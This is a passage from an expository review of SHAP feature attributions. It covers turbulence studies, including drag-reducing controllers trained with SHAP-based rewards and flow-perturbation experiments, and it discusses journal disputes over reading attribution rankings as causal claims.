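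In *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence*, Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa (2024) scored every grid point separately. They marked the points whose scores were more than twice the typical size at that height. About 60% of the marked volume lay inside Reynolds-stress events. Between 10 and 50 wall units from the wall, almost 90% of the marked volume lay inside streaks. Near the middle of the channel, only about 20% of it coincided with vortices. They concluded that SHAP identifies the most important regions objectively and that the classical structures capture only some of them.

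"Important" has a narrow meaning here, because the scores explain the network's forecast error instead of the forecast itself. The error is

M = average of (forecast velocity − simulated velocity)²,

taken over all grid points and all three velocity components. The baseline is a flow without fluctuations, from which the network forecasts badly. From the real flow it forecasts well, and the scores divide the difference between the two errors among the grid points. (The calculation is a form of integrated gradients.)

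In an invented flow where nothing changes during the forecast interval, a network correctly forecasts no change. Point A has a fluctuation of 3 and point B a fluctuation of 1. Setting both to zero would produce squared errors of 9 and 1, so A scores −9 and B scores −1, before averaging. The magnitudes are the fluctuation energies, so A's score is nine times B's even though neither point affects the rest of the flow.

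The example is simplified, since real turbulence changes and a real network also uses each point to forecast its neighbours. But it shows that energetic fluid can score highly just because leaving it out makes the forecast worse. Cremades and colleagues note that a network might rely on different regions if it forecast further ahead or predicted friction at the wall.

### Controllers trained with four rewards

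In *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning* (2025), Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues used the scores to reduce drag in simulations. They covered the wall of a small open channel with 256 controllers that blow fluid into the flow or suck it out. Each controller receives only u and v from the point 15 wall units above it. The controllers share one neural network, trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which the network tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to increase the reward.

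Beneitez and colleagues trained a separate network to reduce each of four quantities: drag, Reynolds-stress events, streaks, and the total magnitude of the SHAP scores. The reward was 1 minus the quantity's current value as a fraction of its value without control, so halving the quantity gave a reward of 0.5. Calculating SHAP scores at every step would have been too slow, so they trained another network on 30,000 snapshots of uncontrolled flow to estimate the scores from the velocities.

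The researchers then tested the trained controllers in a larger channel, starting from 150 different states. They also tested the controllers, without retraining them, at a higher Reynolds number and in a *boundary layer*, the slow region that thickens along a flat plate. The table includes *opposition control*, an older rule that blows or sucks fluid to oppose the vertical motion just above the wall. Net energy saving is the drag reduction minus the power the controllers use.

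| Controller | Drag reduction | Net energy saving | Drag reduction, higher Reynolds number | Drag reduction, boundary layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP reward | 33.7% | 30.6% | 23.5% | 32% |
| Drag reward | 31.9% | 25.9% | 22.5% | 8% |
| Reynolds-stress reward | 26.9% | 26.4% | 18.1% | 8% |
| Streak reward | 20.9% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 0.05% |
| Opposition control | 22.9% | 22.7% | 13.3% | 15% |

The first two columns are for a friction Reynolds number of 180, which was also used in training, and the higher Reynolds number is 550. The SHAP controller did best in every test, by a wide margin in the boundary layer. It led the drag controller by 4.7 points in net energy saving, but only 1.8 of those points came from lower drag. The rest came from gentler blowing and suction, since the drag controller often jumped between full blowing and full suction. None of the rewards penalized power use,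 so a drag reward with such a penalty might have closed some of the gap.

The four controllers performed much more similarly in the small channel used for training, where they reduced drag by 37.4% (SHAP), 36.5% (drag), 36.2% (Reynolds-stress events) and 34.4% (streaks). The larger differences in the table therefore mostly reflect how well each controller carried over to other flows.

For each reward, the researchers ran the training several times and kept the best controller. Testing it from 150 starting states measures its performance precisely. In the larger channel, the 1.8-point lead in drag reduction is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the starting states. It could still be due to chance in training, because the comparison doesn't show whether new training runs would rank the rewards in the same order.

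### Causal knowledge or easier training

Beneitez and colleagues attribute the result to causal information in the scores. They write that the SHAP controller hampers the mechanisms that support turbulence "in a causally informed manner". They accept that SHAP analyses a model's sensitivity and that correlation does not generally imply causation. But they argue that when a model learns from detailed data on how a flow develops over time, its SHAP scores reflect the flow's causal dynamics.

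Part of this argument is sound. The simulation records the whole velocity field, and that field determines what happens next, so there is no hidden common cause like the wear in the pump factory. But the forecasting network learned only from undisturbed turbulence, in which neighbouring velocities vary together. Those data don't determine how the forecast should respond when one region changes and its surroundings stay the same. The Lorenz emulator and GraphCast both forecast well despite responding unrealistically to some changes in their inputs, and the impossibility theorems show that even a correct score may not reveal how a model responds to a small change.

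Beneitez and colleagues offer another explanation, that the SHAP scores may act as "sophisticated reward shaping", which means changing the reward during training so that a good strategy is easier to find. In the flow used for training, no controller can reduce drag more than the best one that the drag reward could in principle produce. If a controller trained on a different reward reduces drag more in that flow, training with the drag reward must have failed to find the best controller. This can easily happen when each controller receives only two velocities from a complicated flow.

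They illustrate the idea with a toy problem in which an agent moves around a square map with many small peaks and earns more reward at higher points. They trained 60 agents, and those trained on a SHAP-based reward did better on average than those trained on height itself, even though both groups were judged on height. The map stays the same whatever the agent does, so there were no dynamics to discover. SHAP helped by steering the agents towards a good region. A SHAP reward can therefore beat a direct one without revealing any causal mechanism.

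A third possibility is that the SHAP reward works by reducing fluctuations in general. Beneitez and colleagues expect lower scores to have this effect, and the mean flow can't sustain turbulence without fluctuations. The streak reward provides some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because it also penalised fluctuations, in u and w, yet gave the smallest drag reduction in the larger channel. However, it left out v, and the controller trained on it increased the fluctuations in v. Nobody tested a reward for reducing all three together.

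The classical structures may still be important, even though the rewards based on them gave weaker results. Each reward used one simple formula for a structure's total intensity, and the choice of formula affected the results. In an exploratory test, a version of the Reynolds-stress reward that kept the sign of uv reduced drag by only about 8%.

The researchers ran the same flow equations with and without control, so the experiment shows that blowing and suction in the pattern the SHAP controller learned causes lower drag in these simulations. An engineer could use that result without knowing why the training worked. But the researchers intervened on the velocity at the wall, and they didn't change the high-scoring regions one at a time to see whether those regions had more influence than others.

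A reward can improve an outcome even if it measures something that has no effect on that outcome. Suppose the first pump factory rewarded a controller for keeping the pumps' bearings cool, and the controller learned to reduce the load on worn pumps. If the lighter load slowed further wear, fewer pumps would fail, even though heat never caused a failure.

### Surprising changes in velocity

If SHAP selected only energetic fluid, researchers could replace it with a much simpler calculation. Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues (2026), in *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence*, looked for something else that the selected regions have in common. They used *conditional surprisal*, which measures how unusual a change in velocity is, given the velocity at the start:

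S = −log f(Y | X).

X is the velocity along the flow at one point. Y is the velocity five viscous time units later, at the point downstream where the average flow would have carried the fluid. The function f describes how common Y is among points at the same height that started with velocity X. If velocities came in a few categories, an outcome with a probability of one half would have a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% would have a surprisal of 4.6. The calculation uses only the simulated flow, not the forecasting network.

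Selection was most strongly associated with fluctuation energy. Even among points with similar surprisal, SHAP often selected high-energy fluid hundreds of times as frequently as low-energy fluid, or more. At a Reynolds number of 125, the selected fluid had about 3.4 to 7 times the average energy for its height inside classical structures, and 1.5 to 3 times outside them.

Surprisal added information mainly outside the classical structures. The researchers compared points 5 to 12 wall units from the wall that had similar energy and height but surprisal above or below the median. Outside the classical structures, SHAP selected high-surprisal points about 11 times as often as low-surprisal points at a Reynolds number of 125, and about 5 times as often at 550. Inside the structures, it selected them only about 1.3 times as often at both Reynolds numbers.

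The factor of 11 applies to very little fluid. At the lower Reynolds number, selected fluid outside the classical structures fills about 0.2% of the flow between 12 and 20 wall units from the wall, and accounts for less than 1% of the total score there. Surprisal is also closely related to the size of the velocity change. When a random selected point outside the classical structures was compared with an unselected point at similar energy and height, the selected point had the higher surprisal 88% of the time and the larger velocity change 85% of the time. Among points with velocity changes of similar size, the selected point had the higher surprisal 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

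Some selected structures contain a fast region next to a slow one, separated by a surface where u is zero. Highly surprising changes were about three times as common near these surfaces as near other surfaces where u is zero. When the researchers matched the surfaces for fluctuation energy and gave each one equal weight, the ratio was statistically compatible with one, so most of the difference was due to energy. This does not affect the factors of 11 and 5, which already compare fluid of similar energy.

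An association with surprisal doesn't show that the selected fluid influences the rest of the flow. A boat rocking in the wake of a passing ship moves in an unusual way, but it did not make the wake. SHAP and surprisal may also pick out the same large changes simply because both use the later velocity field. Reverte-Badillo and colleagues state that associations with attributions do not establish the causal influence that perturbing the flow would measure. Their team includes all three researchers who wrote the 2024 study that called SHAP an objective guide to importance.

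*X-CAL* (Sanchis-Agudo, Cremades and colleagues, 2026), by members of the group, uses a different method for the causal analysis. It compresses the flow around a square cylinder into a few variables and measures how much information each one carries about the future of the others. It uses SHAP only to find which parts of the flow each variable represents. The information measure is also calculated from observations of the flow, without intervening on it.

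### Perturbing the flow itself

Jiménez had already measured influence by intervention in his 2018 paper. He simulated two-dimensional turbulence, deleted the vorticity (local rotation) in one part of the flow, and ran the equations forward from both the original and the altered state. He called a region *significant* if deleting its vorticity made the two flows diverge strongly. The most significant regions were vortices, and the least significant were the stretched areas between them.

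The result depended partly on how he altered the flow. Setting a region's velocity to zero, instead of its vorticity, roughly halved the contrast between the most and least significant regions. Zeroing the velocity only moves the rotation to the region's edge. Perturbation experiments therefore involve a choice much like the choice of baseline in SHAP, but the true equations determine the response.

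Osawa and Jiménez (2024), in *Causal features in turbulent channel flow*, applied the method to a three-dimensional channel at a friction Reynolds number of about 600. In each of roughly 256,000 runs, they removed the fluctuations from one small cube of fluid by replacing the velocities at each height with their average over the cube. They then adjusted the flow to conserve mass and measured the energy ε of the difference between the altered and original flows as both developed.

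They measured significance in two ways:

absolute: log<sub>10</sub>[ε(t) / ε(∞)]

relative: log<sub>10</sub>[ε(t) / ε(0)].

Here ε(0) is the initial difference and ε(∞) is the level it reaches once the two flows have nothing in common. Suppose removing a strong eddy creates a difference of 100 that grows to 1,000, while removing a weak eddy creates a difference of 1 that grows to 50. The strong eddy has the greater absolute significance, but the weak one has the greater relative significance because its difference grew 50-fold instead of 10-fold.

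Absolute significance mostly reflected how much the researchers had removed, since its best predictors were the initial size of the perturbation and closely related quantities. Relative significance was more informative about the flow. Near the wall, perturbations grew fastest where the shear was strong, that is, where velocity changed sharply with height. Farther out, they grew fastest in sweeps, which carried them down towards the strong shear, and slowest in ejections, which carried them away from it.

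This only partly supports the SHAP rankings. Cremades and colleagues note that both approaches highlight sweeps near the wall. But in their 2023 study, ejections received three quarters of the total score, whereas Osawa and Jiménez associate ejections with the perturbations that grew least.

The two findings can both be correct because the methods measure different things. SHAP compares the real flow with one that has no fluctuations, which favors energetic fluid, as absolute significance also does. Osawa and Jimenez, in *Machine identification of causally important events in turbulent channel flow*, also associate large absolute effects with velocity interfaces, which resemble the surfaces between fast and slow fluid in the SHAP-selected structures. The time spans also differ, since the network predicts the flow five viscous time units ahead, while in one typical case the perturbation runs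 separated significant from insignificant cubes most clearly after about 100.

### A test that would decide between the explanations

Researchers could test whether SHAP identifies influential fluid by perturbing regions that it selects and regions that it doesn't, then comparing the changes in the later flow. Reverte-Badillo and colleagues say that such an experiment is needed. The regions in each pair should have the same size, height, fluctuation energy and local shear, and the perturbations should start with equal energy. If perturbing the selected regions changed the later flow more, their scores would contain information about influence that those simpler measurements miss; otherwise, the scores would add nothing to them.

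The experiment looks feasible. Each of the longer runs by Osawa and Jiménez took about six minutes on one graphics processor, so perturbing both members of 1,000 matched pairs would take about eight days. The small patches outside the classical structures would be harder to test, because a cube large enough to perturb might also include the energetic regions next to them.

To explain why the controllers succeeded, researchers would need to train many controllers with each reward, as Beneitez and colleagues did with the toy problem, and add a reward for reducing fluctuation energy at each height. They could also shuffle the SHAP scores among regions with similar energy and height, then train controllers on the shuffled scores. If those controllers reduced drag just as much, the locations of high SHAP scores could not explain the reduction.

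Success in both tests would be most useful for laboratory flows, where nobody can rerun the same turbulence with one region removed. Cremades and colleagues have applied SHAP to measurements from a flat plate towed through a water tank, at a friction Reynolds number of 1,377. Large ejections again received the highest scores, but the measurements alone can't show whether removing the ejections would have changed the flow more than removing anything else.

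## Disputes in scientific and engineering journals

Unlike the turbulence researchers, most researchers who publish SHAP scores can't rerun their system with one part changed. They have records, a model and a ranking. Their descriptions of what the ranking means have led to disputes in journals of water research, materials science, medicine and climate modelling.

### Three common misreadings

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that have appeared in published applied papers:

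- A feature caused the prediction to be positive.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score.
- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of these three statements without strong assumptions about how the data arose. The first two are only about the model, so arithmetic can refute them. If the average prediction is 3 and a feature scores +1 in a prediction of 4, the prediction is still positive without that point. In the linear pump model, a bearing at 80 °C scores +10 percentage points, but one more degree raises the predicted risk by only half a percentage point. The third statement is about the world, and it is false in the first pump factory, where temperature has the highest score but no effect on failures.

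Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. It covers the baseline, the value function, the grouping of features, random seeds and tests of the method. Reporting these details would prevent some arguments, because two teams that fill in unknown features differently are computing different quantities. But only the last item, on known failure modes, would prompt researchers to discuss how attributions can be misread as causal, so they could complete the other nine and still call their top feature a cause.

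### A careful study of live births

In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 7,773 egg retrievals at a Chinese hospital would lead to a live birth. The woman's age had the highest average absolute SHAP score (0.494), followed by embryo quality (0.451). They state that these scores measure association within the model, and that a high score is not evidence that changing the variable would change the chance of a birth. They note that the records may omit confounders, and that the two scores don't represent independent effects because younger women tend to produce better embryos. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* also describes SHAP values as properties of the fitted model rather than of the biology.

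Even Fu and colleagues sometimes go further than this. *Gain*, an older measure that adds up how much a model's splits on a feature reduce training error, had ranked embryo quality first and age third. From the difference between this ranking and the SHAP ranking, they suggest that age has more influence on differences between individual patients. But the rankings could differ simply because the gain ranking came from a model with all the candidate features and the SHAP ranking from a different kind of model with only eight.

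A comparison of models supports the more modest claim that embryo data help to predict births, whatever their causal role. On AUROC, the measure used in the watermark experiment, a model with only the information available before treatment scored 0.693, and a model that also used embryo data scored 0.761.

### What counts as a driver

Researchers often call high-scoring features "drivers", which can mean that the features change the model's prediction or that they change the actual outcome. Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2021), in *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI*, studied why the frequency of European power grids strays from 50 Hz. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than consumers use and falls when they supply less. The researchers trained tree-based models on five years of hourly records with 66 features, including prices,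 forecast errors and *ramps*, the hourly changes in demand and in the output of each type of power station. They explained the models with marginal SHAP.

One model predicted how fast the grid frequency changes at the start of each hour, when power stations move to new schedules. Upward ramps by fast generators, such as hydropower, raised the predicted rate of change, while upward ramps by slow generators lowered it. British gas plants are fast, but their SHAP scores followed the pattern of slow generators. Kruse and colleagues explain that gas plants provide most of Britain's balancing power, so the change in frequency causes the gas ramp, rather than the reverse. The SHAP chart could not have revealed this, because it looks the same whether a generator offsets a change in frequency or responds to it.

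There is much better evidence that forecast errors are a driver in the Nordic grid. An error in forecasting demand or generation leaves the two out of balance, which physically changes the frequency, and Nordic grid operators had already reported the problem. The evidence for electricity prices is weaker. Kruse and colleagues write in their abstract that prices drive the effort needed to control the frequency, and price was the top feature for this effort in Britain. But prices and control effort are both high by day and low at night. Although the model also received demand and the hour, a model can still rely on a feature that summarises other causes, as the subscription model did with advertising spend.

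Kruse and colleagues warn in the body of their paper that SHAP values only suggest causal relationships, which domain knowledge or experiments must then confirm, and that hourly data partly hide the order of events. These warnings do not appear in the title or abstract.

*Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* has less support for calling features "drivers" of staff leaving. The researchers retrained a neural network 20 times, and the SHAP rankings had an average correlation of 0.94. The same seven features, including overtime, job involvement and being single, ranked highest in every run. This shows that the ranking is reproducible, but all the runs used the same dataset, so a confounder would have affected every one of them. The dataset is also synthetic, so it can't show why real employees resign.

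### Takefuji's objection

Yoshiyasu Takefuji has published a series of comments criticising feature importance rankings. In *Reevaluating feature importance in machine learning* (*Water Research*, 2025), he disputes how Maußner and colleagues interpreted SHAP rankings from several models. He argues that SHAP inherits the biases of the model it explains, and that there are no true values against which to check a feature's importance.

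Mohan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict Kamlet–Taft parameters, which describe how a solvent interacts with the molecules dissolved in it. In *Critical evaluation of feature importance assessment in FFNN-based models*, Takefuji (2025) accuses them of conflating accurate predictions with valid importance scores. Researchers can check a model's predictions against measured outcomes, but high accuracy doesn't validate its importance scores.

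Takefuji is right that accuracy doesn't validate importance. The Lorenz emulator forecast almost perfectly, yet its sensitivities tended to be least realistic where its forecasts were best. But his claim about ground truth is too broad, because whether a ground truth is available depends on what "importance" means. Researchers can measure an input's influence on the model by changing that input, and an experiment can sometimes measure a causal effect. Many disputed rankings have no ground truth and also don't define importance.

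Some researchers would accept a ranking if the model were accurate enough. *Application of machine learning models on predicting the length of hospital stay* reports very different rankings from models with accuracies of about 70% to 80%. It advises against basing clinical decisions on importance scores alone unless accuracy is close to 100%. However, even a perfectly accurate model can rely on a proxy. The research group SysBioBig argues instead, in *New article published on IEEE Access*, that models with poor accuracy can still give reliable rankings. Its experiments assessed the rankings' stability, which doesn't establish that they were causally correct.

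### Would a rank correlation be better?

Takefuji recommends Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau, each with a p-value. Spearman's correlation measures how closely the order of the cases by one feature matches their order by the outcome. Kendall's tau compares the cases in pairs and measures how consistently the case with the higher feature value also has the higher outcome. Both have an advantage over SHAP because they don't need a model, so they don't change when somebody retrains a model or adds another feature.

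But both measure association, which a confounder can create. In the first pump factory, Spearman's correlation between temperature and failure and Kendall's tau, with the usual correction for ties, are both 0.38. The p-value is far below one in a million, but cooling the pumps would prevent no failures. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the association, but it doesn't rule out wear as the cause.

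The table shows Spearman's correlation for three of the earlier examples, assuming normally distributed variables. The SHAP scores come from models that include the second feature.

| Feature | Spearman's correlation with the outcome | SHAP score at a value of 1 | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-cream sales | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Fertiliser | 0.79 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Engine microphone | 0 | −1 | 0 |

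The rank correlation gives the right answer for fertiliser, which matters, and for the engine microphone, which doesn't, but the wrong answer for ice cream. It can also miss a real effect that changes direction. If plants grow best at moderate temperatures, the correlation between temperature and growth may be close to zero, even though frost and extreme heat kill them.

Kruse and colleagues found such a disagreement in real data from continental Europe. Nuclear ramps correlated positively with the rate of change of frequency, but SHAP indicated a negative relationship. Correlated features can reverse a sign in this way, as unrecorded product need did for discounts in the subscription business. A model that includes the correlated feature, such as hydropower ramps, could recover the correct sign that a correlation ignoring it would miss.

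### How researchers have replied

Takefuji (2025), in *Reassessing Machine Learning Techniques for Electrocatalyst Design*, criticised a SHAP analysis described in a review by Gu, Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Electrocatalysts are materials that speed up electrochemical reactions, for example in fuel cells. Gu and colleagues replied that the analysis came from Ding and colleagues, whose work they had only summarised. Ding's team had tried nine kinds of model for predicting fuel-cell performance and explained the best one, a neural network. They compared the SHAP ranking with results from other explanation methods, manual feature selection and two techniques for summarising data, and ran experiments. Gu and colleagues agreed that feature importance has no definitive ground truth, but argued that tests against domain knowledge or synthetic data can reduce the risk of misinterpretation.

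Some of these checks are more informative than others. Principal component analysis and t-SNE summarise patterns in whatever variables they are given, so if they are given only the inputs, they can't show which inputs affect performance. In the comment, Takefuji also suggested unsupervised methods, which have the same weakness because they don't use the outcome.

Explanation methods agree in some comparisons and disagree in others. In *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting*, a data-centre study, SHAP, permutation importance and integrated gradients ranked the features almost identically at one sensor, with correlations of 0.88 to 1.00. LIME's correlations with them were only 0.44 to 0.61. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the correlation was −0.46 between SHAP and permutation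 importance and 0.24 between SHAP and LIME. With 12 features, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods often disagree because they compute different quantities, so researchers should first check whether the methods used the same output, baseline and value function. Even full agreement between methods would not remove a confounder that affects the model they explain.

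Experiments can provide much better evidence, depending on what the researchers vary. If chemists build the fuel cell that a model ranks highest and it performs well, they have confirmed the model's prediction. To test whether a particular ingredient matters, they need to change only that ingredient.

Takefuji's comments were part of a wider exchange of letters. *Reply to the Letter to the Editor* (Fraunhoffer, Iovanna and Dusetti, 2025) responded in *Annals of Oncology* to his comparison of chi-squared tests with machine-learning feature selection. *Addressing bias in feature importances derived from XGBoost* (Atias and Obolski, 2025) answered criticism in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*. In *Response to addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution*, Meng and Zhang replied to a similar letter by Souichi Oka and colleagues about chemical changes to RNA. They said they had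 used one model for prediction and another for attribution, and SHAP only as an exploratory tool. This defence is reasonable if a paper also presents its conclusions as exploratory.

### Understanding a model's parts

One critique from climate science is that attributions reveal little about a model's internal workings. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of understanding: knowing how well a model performs (*instrumental*), knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs (*statistical*), and being able to trace a success or failure to a particular part of the model (*component-level*).

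Scientists who build physics-based climate models often achieve the third kind. When a simulation has too little cloud cover, for example, they may be able to trace the error to the equations that represent clouds, correct them and run the model again. SHAP provides only statistical understanding. It might show that a network relies on humidity, but not which part of the network misuses it. O'Loughlin and colleagues warn that a physically plausible attribution may have little to do with how the network reached its output.

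O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend building networks from parts with known functions, such as the layers Beucler and colleagues designed to force a climate network's outputs to conserve energy. They acknowledge that even physics-based models are hard to analyze part by part, because the parts interact, and that a model can be right for the wrong reasons.

Understanding a model's components makes the model easier to repair and gives scientists better grounds for trusting it in new conditions. But this is still knowledge about the model. A layer that conserves energy is physically realistic because physicists had already established conservation of energy, and the layer can't reveal a cause that nobody measured.

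Gambhir and colleagues make a related distinction in their review of machine learning in physics. They use *interpretability* for understanding a model's structure and *explainability* for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, but it would no longer describe our universe. They think a scientific discovery needs both. An emulator can be less interpretable because the original simulation already provides much of the connection to physics.

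By these definitions, SHAP can contribute to interpretability, but explainability requires knowledge from elsewhere. In the power-grid study, the scores indicated how the model responded to each type of generator, and the researchers used their knowledge of ramping speeds to interpret those responses physically. The risk is that an expert can find a plausible explanation for almost any ranking. When British gas plants didn't fit the pattern, Kruse and colleagues attributed the exception to the plants' well-established balancing role, but the scores alone are not a test of that explanation.

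### The case for readable models

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that researchers should, where possible, replace opaque models with readable ones for important decisions. They compare an attribution to an estate agent who tells a client that a house's price depends on its roof and garden but not how. A readable model would show the calculation. A separate explanation can also introduce errors of its own, so if it looks strange, the user may not know whether the model or the explanation is wrong.

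Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that readable models are generally no less accurate than complex ones for noisy data in tables, contrary to the usual objection. Noise often leaves many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and some of these are likely to be simple. When she and her colleagues predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The simpler models also let power engineers spot problems in the data. She accepts that complex neural networks have a large advantage in tasks such as image recognition, where the correct label is usually clear.

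The live-birth study gives her some support. With only pre-treatment information, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.691, almost the same as the more complex model's 0.693. With the eight final features, it reached 0.737, compared with 0.762 for the complex model. A clinic might accept the lower AUROC for a model that doctors can check by hand.

However, a readable coefficient isn't necessarily causal. In the harvest model, fertiliser's coefficient is zero even though fertiliser affects the crop. Rudin makes the same distinction, writing that a model can use past crimes to predict future ones even if the past crimes don't cause them.

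For causal questions, she prefers methods that don't depend on interpreting a single model. One is *matching*, which compares cases that are almost identical except for the variable of interest. Analysts can inspect each matched group to judge whether the comparison is fair, but they can match only on recorded variables. In the pump factory, a hot pump and a cool one might have the same load and vibration but different amounts of unrecorded wear, so matching them would repeat the manager's mistake.

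### The defence of imperfect explanations

Christoph Molnar, who has written a book on SHAP, thinks that some critics demand too much. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an article in his newsletter Mindful Modeler, he calls this "explainability perfectionism". He once got an electric shock from touching a toaster's heating element with a spoon, but he still thinks toasters are worth having. Likewise, he argues, an example in which SHAP misleads does not show that people should stop using it, and they should ask whether it does more good than harm.

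Molnar notes that SHAP correctly describes linear models and sums of one-feature functions. In his experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of how a model works, though he admits that this evidence is anecdotal and that measuring the overall benefit would be almost impossible. His examples concern how well SHAP describes models, so they don't support causal claims. In an earlier survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl listed causal interpretation and dependent features among the problems researchers must solve before applying these methods successfully to science.

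Whether SHAP does more good than harm depends on how people use the scores. A programmer who investigates a suspicious feature and finds nothing wrong has lost an afternoon. The factory manager lost much more because he bought cooling jackets without checking further.

Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that SHAP and LIME can help people check whether sensitive features, such as race or gender, unduly affect an opaque model's outputs. This use requires no causal claim about the world. It concerns a feature's influence on the model, which marginal SHAP is better suited to measure. But as with the altered census network, a score of zero does not show that a model doesn't discriminate. Sarpong and Commey also describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can deliberately hide discrimination. Their model discriminates on real cases but not on the unrealistic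 combinations of features that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations make it look fair.

Geoscientists have found attributions useful for detecting errors in models. For example, researchers found that GraphCast was too sensitive to moisture by using gradients to compare it with a physical model. This comparison required the gradients to describe GraphCast correctly, but not to reveal what causes storms.

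Attributions can also suggest what to investigate next. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a climate network by Labe and Barnes that relied heavily on data from the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia. A climate scientist could change conditions in one of those regions in a physical simulation and see how the climate responds. Kruse and colleagues recommend adjusting hydropower ramps to make the grid more stable. Grid operators could test whether the ramps affect the grid's stability by adjusting them at randomly chosen hours and comparing the grid frequency with that in other hours.
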